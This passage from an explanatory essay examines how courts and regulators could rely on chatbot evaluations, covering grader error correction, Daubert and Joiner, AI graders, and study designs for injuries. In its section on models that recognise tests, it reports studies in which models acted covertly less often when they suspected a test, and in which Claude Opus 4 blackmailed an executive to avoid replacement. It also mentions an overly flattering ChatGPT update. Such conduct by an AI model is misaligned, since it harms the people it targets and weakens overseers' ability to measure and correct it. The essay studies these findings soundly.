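If *p* is the true rate, *q* the apparent one, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

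*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*), and therefore *p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The corrected error rate is (0.0648 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0348/0.87, or 4%. Without the correction, even a perfect chatbot would seem to fail 3% of the time. A regulator could then wrongly accuse its maker of falsely advertising an error rate below 1%.

The same grader would *understate* a high rate. If 65% of a set of images were sexualised, it would report about 60%, because it would miss more sexualised images than it wrongly flagged. So nobody can tell whether grading errors raise or lower the measured rate without knowing roughly what the true rate is.

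A good overall score can hide this problem. Developers often rate software by its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of flagged cases that are real. Software with an F1 score of 95% might find every sexualised image, but nearly one in ten of the images it flags would be harmless. Or it might never flag a harmless image but miss nearly one in ten of the sexualised ones. If such software had produced the Center's count, the true total would be about 2.7 million images in the first case and about 3.3 million in the second. That range is ten times as wide as the interval from sampling.

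For very rare outputs, false alarms can outnumber real cases. A grader with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 5,000 of the five million Claude records, compared with roughly 300 real requests for lyrics. A grader with 97% specificity would flag about 600 of the 20,000 Grok images as showing children even if none of them did. Anyone counting something this rare needs people to check every flagged item. That removes most false alarms but doesn't recover the cases the software missed, so the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

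The correction is also only as accurate as the figures used in it. Suppose experts test the health chatbot's grader on 200 answers they know to be right, and it wrongly flags six. That is 3%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. Those two values give corrected failure rates of 5.7% and 0.1%, a range far too wide to be useful, even though the grader reviewed 100,000 conversations. If the experts instead tested it on 5,000 right answers and it wrongly flagged 150, the corrected rate would be between about 3.4% and 4.5%, before allowing for any doubt about the grader's sensitivity.

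## What an evaluation needs before a court or regulator can rely on it

Even an accurate count of wrong answers must be admitted as evidence before a court can rely on it. In a US federal case, an expert usually has to explain the count, and the judge first decides whether the jury may hear that expert.

### What judges check first

The test comes from *Daubert*, the Bendectin case. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, describes the trial judge under that decision as a "gatekeeper" who admits expert testimony only if it is "not only relevant, but reliable". The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) breaks this into four requirements. Whoever calls the expert must show that, more likely than not:

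- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

A careful measurement of a chatbot's failure rate could meet all four requirements if the dispute is about the rate. If the expert also claimed that the chatbot had injured a particular user, the last requirement would be the hardest to meet.

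The leading example of experts concluding more than their evidence supports is the U.S. Supreme Court case *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician, often put his hands into transformer fluid, some of which turned out to contain chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer after smoking for about eight years. His experts blamed the PCBs partly because infant mice had developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. But Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different kind of cancer.

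The experts also cited four studies of people. Two reported extra lung cancers but didn't link them to PCBs. The third didn't mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil. The Court held that the trial judge could exclude the experts' testimony because there was "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

An evaluation built from the most provocative prompts its testers could invent resembles the studies in General Electric v. Joiner that gave mice huge doses of a chemical. It may show how the system responds to extreme prompts, but an expert would have to explain why the results apply to ordinary users. Justice Breyer, concurring in Joiner, thought that judges face especially subtle questions when experts use general levels of risk to prove what caused one person's injury.

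But *Joiner* doesn't make the outcome predictable. Appeal courts must defer to the trial judge, so another judge might have admitted the same testimony. Justice Stevens also objected that several studies might together support a conclusion that none could support alone. Someone suing over a chatbot will often have evidence like that, with one study of its answers, another of how people use it and a third of users' health.

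Rule 702 doesn't bind state courts, which have their own rules, or regulators deciding whether to open an investigation. Several regulators opened investigations into Grok based on news reports. But a regulator that sues in federal court needs experts whose testimony satisfies the rule.

### When another AI did the grading

Many evaluations use one AI system to grade another's answers. The tested system's answers are the conduct in dispute, so nobody is asking the court to believe them. But the expert does want the court to accept that an answer the grader marked "dangerous" was dangerous.

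American law already requires an expert who relies on such labels to show that the grader is reliable, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin sees a gap for witnesses who aren't experts, because no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

A proposed Rule 707 would have closed that gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the responsible committee decided not to advance the rule for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.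 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving slowly toward shelving the project.

The committee did redraft the rule before shelving it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the new version would ordinarily require an expert, but would let a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. A draft note suggests what judges should look at:

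- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing side have access to it.

A judge applying Rule 702 to an AI grader could sensibly ask the same questions, though none of this is law. They are also worth asking about the chatbot under test.

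### From the test to real conversations

Suppose testers write 500 prompts designed to make the health chatbot fail, and it gives 150 wrong answers. This proves that the chatbot can fail and gives engineers specific failures to investigate. It doesn't prove a 30% failure rate among users, because the testers didn't draw the prompts from what users type. If one in 50 logged conversations resembles these prompts, such conversations add about 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate (30% of 2%). Estimating the overall rate also requires testing the other 98% of conversations.

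A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem. Simulated users can be a misleading substitute. In the British experiment described earlier, Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures they saw with real people.

The grader may also find problems because someone told it to look for them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise a conversation in which the assistant behaved well, Claude will find a criticism, however small. Anthropic advises them to offer a "nothing notable" option and not to draw conclusions about harm without one. It also removed one question from a partner's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

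The usual safeguard is to have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. These reviewers shouldn't know the grader's label, which company made the chatbot or which side is paying them. The previous section explains how to correct the rate for the errors they find.

Human checkers disagree too. OpenAI built its *HealthBench* test (Arora and colleagues, 2025) with 262 physicians, and compared an AI grader with physicians at judging whether answers met set criteria. The grader did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas, which means that the physicians often disagreed with one another. A party that picks strict physicians will get a higher failure rate than one that picks lenient ones, so the expert should report how often the physicians agreed.

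Investigators also have to test the version of the system that the affected people used. OpenAI released an overly flattering update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Someone who tested ChatGPT in mid-May would have learned little about what it told users that weekend. Testing the versions before and after the update might not help either, because the update behaved differently from both. Many researchers also test models through the programming interface (API), which can leave out the hidden instructions, filters and stored memories that ordinary users get. The developer would be right to object to such a test unless the researchers showed that those features made little difference.

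### Models that recognise a test

Even the right version may behave differently when it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

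Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

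*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported a wider gap. The researchers put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so something else may explain part of the difference.

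In both experiments, models behaved better when they treated the situation as a test. If that pattern is general, tests understate the failure rate, which is a bigger problem for a maker relying on its own results than for a claimant relying on hers. But a test could also overstate the rate, because a model that treats an emergency as fiction may give advice it would never give a real patient.

Signs that a conversation is a test probably matter less for the health chatbot than for an AI agent that might break rules, because a model that gets a dose wrong because it lacks the correct information will do so with or without those signs. An investigator can check whether the test is realistic by comparing its failure rate with the rate in logged conversations on the same topics. If the chatbot fails in 1% of test conversations and 4% of logged ones, something about the test is unrealistic, and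 the court should prefer the logs. Replaying real conversations up to the user's last message also helps, since they contain fewer signs of a test than invented cases do.

### From wrong answers to injuries

To find out whether wrong answers hurt people, researchers have to follow up with the people who received them. For the original chatbot, they might use the logs to choose 400 users who got wrong answers and 400 who got right ones. If everyone replied, the researchers would expect to find about 108 injured people in the first group (27%) and eight in the second (2%).

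Not everyone will reply, however. Suppose 80% of injured people do, because they are angry or want compensation, but only 40% of the others. The injury rates would then appear to be about 43% and 4%, and the apparent gap between the groups would grow from 25 percentage points to 39. Deaths would have the opposite effect, because people who died cannot reply. Hospital records would solve much of this, but researchers need names to find the right records. If the logs are de-identified, an independent body could hold the key that links them to names, match the conversations with the hospital records and release only the totals.

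Researchers should also choose a follow-up study's outcome in advance and make it specific. "Reached hospital more than six hours after the first symptom" is much more informative than "not feeling better", the answer callers counted in the Nairobi trial.

Asking users whether the AI caused the outcome is a poor substitute for comparing outcomes with and without it. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but people can still be wrong about whether a tool helps or hinders their own work. An injured user could also be wrong about whether she would have gone to hospital without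 the AI.

### From injuries to extra injuries

Comparing users who got wrong answers with users who got right ones works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. People who play down their symptoms, for example, may be more likely to get wrong answers.

Random assignment deals with this. A maker about to release a new version could give it to half its users, chosen at random, and compare injuries in the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between injury rates of 3% and 2%, it would need about 3,800 people with urgent symptoms in each half, which a popular chatbot could reach quickly. The maker couldn't ethically give people a version it believed to be dangerous, but often it won't know which version is safer until it has compared them.

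A staggered release may provide nearly as good evidence as a randomised one. Suppose a health insurer adds the chatbot to its app for northern members in March and southern members in June. Between winter and spring, the share of members with urgent symptoms who suffer lasting injuries rises from 2% to 3.2% in the north and from 2% to 2.2% in the south.

| | Winter | Spring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
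| North (chatbot from March) | 2.0% | 3.2% | +1.2 points |
| South (no chatbot until June) | 2.0% | 2.2% | +0.2 points |
| Difference | | | 1.0 point |

Something else, perhaps crowded hospitals, raised injuries slightly in both regions. Subtracting the southern change leaves an increase of 1 point attributable to the chatbot, while a before-and-after comparison in the north alone would have overstated the effect by a fifth. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot, which researchers can partly test by comparing their changes in earlier years. It also requires that most members use the chatbot. If only one in ten did, the difference would shrink to about 0.1 points and could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

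Researchers also have to decide what to compare the chatbot with. Suppose 2% of people delay care and suffer injury if they consult nobody, 2.5% if they use a search engine and 1% if they phone a nurse. A chatbot with a rate of 3% then adds 1, 0.5 or 2 percentage points, respectively. A claimant suing over her own injury needs a comparison with what she would have done without the chatbot. If the maker advertised its chatbot as safer than searching the web, a regulator needs a comparison with a search engine. A maker will prefer the alternative with the highest injury rate, so the parties should agree on the comparison before anyone sees the results.

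### Who runs the test

The maker has the logs and the old versions but has reason to want a low rate, while the claimant has reason to want a high one and usually lacks the logs. Either can produce a misleading number without lying. If a tester tries 20 unrelated criteria, and each has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference when there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

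A plan written and dated in advance removes most of that freedom. It should state the version of the system, the source of the prompts, the definition of a failure, the number of runs, the comparison to be made and the reasons for leaving out any result. The tester should also disclose every attempt, because 30 dangerous answers are a 30% failure rate in 100 tries but only 0.3% in 10,000. The music publishers and Anthropic have argued at length over this issue.

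An independent researcher with access to real conversations would be better placed than either side. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2026 with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote its own questions, Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations, and software tallied the answers or grouped similar ones. The researchers received the totals and descriptions of the groups, but never saw the conversations.

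The researchers had a good deal of independence. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. They tested their questions on public chat data before the real run. Anthropic chose a period on either side of a new model's release so that METR could compare how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before and after. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

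This kind of study would have several weaknesses as evidence in a lawsuit. Claude graded conversations that people had with Claude, and outsiders couldn't check its labels against the original conversations. The samples excluded business customers and anyone using the model through its programming interface. The software dropped any group of conversations below a minimum size, so a rare but deadly failure might not appear in the results. For example, a failure in six of every 100,000 conversations would appear only about 15 times in 250,000.

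Anthropic also had the final say over what to share. It withheld or edited groups that covered 4.28% of Stanford's conversations, 3.85% of Oxford's and 2.96% of METR's, mostly, it seems, to avoid describing how users had got round its safeguards. Even small shares like these can matter when the failure rate is also small. Suppose a study found failures in 4% of the conversations it could see, and a company had withheld 4.28% of all conversations. The true rate could be anywhere from 3.8%, if none of the withheld conversations contained failures, to 8.1%, if all of them did. Anthropic gave its partners a brief reason for each removal and published the shares, which at least makes this calculation possible.

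The system is designed to protect users' privacy, so it can't help any of them prove a claim. Anthropic counts any link between a result and a real person as a successful attack. Each study also draws a new random sample, so nobody can follow users over time to see who was hurt. A court that wanted both privacy and evidence of injury would need another arrangement, such as a court order letting an independent expert read the conversations.

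### What the maker will argue

An evaluation measures a rate, which other teams can reproduce even if the chatbot gives a different answer every time. A maker's lawyers may cite those varying answers to argue that nobody can reproduce the test. If the true rate of wrong answers is 4%, about 95% of samples of 1,000 conversations will contain between 28 and 52 wrong answers. If a second team found 300, there would be a problem with one of the two tests.

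AI makers may also object that outsiders chose unrealistic prompts. This objection is often reasonable, but it is weaker when the maker has the real conversations and won't produce a sample. In Getty's case against Stability, the judge held a similar failure against Getty, which had chosen not to ask for Stability's stored images. It would be fair to apply the same reasoning to a company that withholds its own logs.

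A maker that has since repaired its chatbot can fairly argue that the old failure rate doesn't justify an order about the new version. But the repair doesn't undo earlier injuries or make an earlier advertisement true. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a claimant from using the repair to prove that the old version was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. The rule does allow such evidence if the company denies that a fix was possible. The claimant should therefore test the old version directly.

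A more worrying argument is that companies will stop testing if courts use the results against them. Workday has already kept its bias tests out of its case by conducting them through lawyers. Courts can reduce the incentive not to test by treating a failure to test as carelessness, much as the FTC did with Rite Aid, but only if they can tell what a careful company would have tested.

The most damaging argument against relying on an evaluation is that it takes many steps to get from test results to harm. An expert who starts with test prompts has to draw conclusions about real use, true failures, the right version, normal behaviour, injuries and finally extra injuries. If the six steps were independent and she were 90% sure of each, she would be only about 53% sure of the conclusion. Under *Joiner*, a judge has good reason to ask about each step.

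The best reply is to measure injuries more directly. If a maker randomly gives users two versions and researchers count injuries from hospital records, they don't have to invent prompts, grade answers or worry that the model recognised a test. This would measure the difference in injuries that other studies only estimate. It wouldn't explain why one version hurt more people, so claimants would still want graded logs to show the fault. No published study of chatbots has yet done this for a serious diagnosed injury, as discussed in the earlier section on excess risk.

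Some claims need less than this. The table gives the weakest design that could plausibly support each kind of claim, assuming investigators tested the right version and people checked the grading blind. These pairings are an inference from the rules, cases and studies discussed so far, and no court or regulator has adopted them.

| Claim | Weakest design that could support it | What it would still leave open |
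|---|---|---|
| False advertising of a stated rate | A random sample of the uses that the advertisement covers | Whether anyone was hurt |
| Defect | Realistic prompts, given to this chatbot and to a comparable or safer one | Whether the defect caused any injury |
| General causation | A comparison of injuries among similar people with and without the exposure, such as a staggered release | How many people were injured, and which ones |
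| Group damages | A randomised or staggered comparison among the people covered by the claim, large enough to give a narrow range for the extra injuries | Who should receive the money, and whether the law allows an award without knowing |
| Specific causation | The claimant's own log, evidence of what she did next, and a comparison showing that such an answer more than doubles the risk for people like her | Whether she would have been injured anyway |
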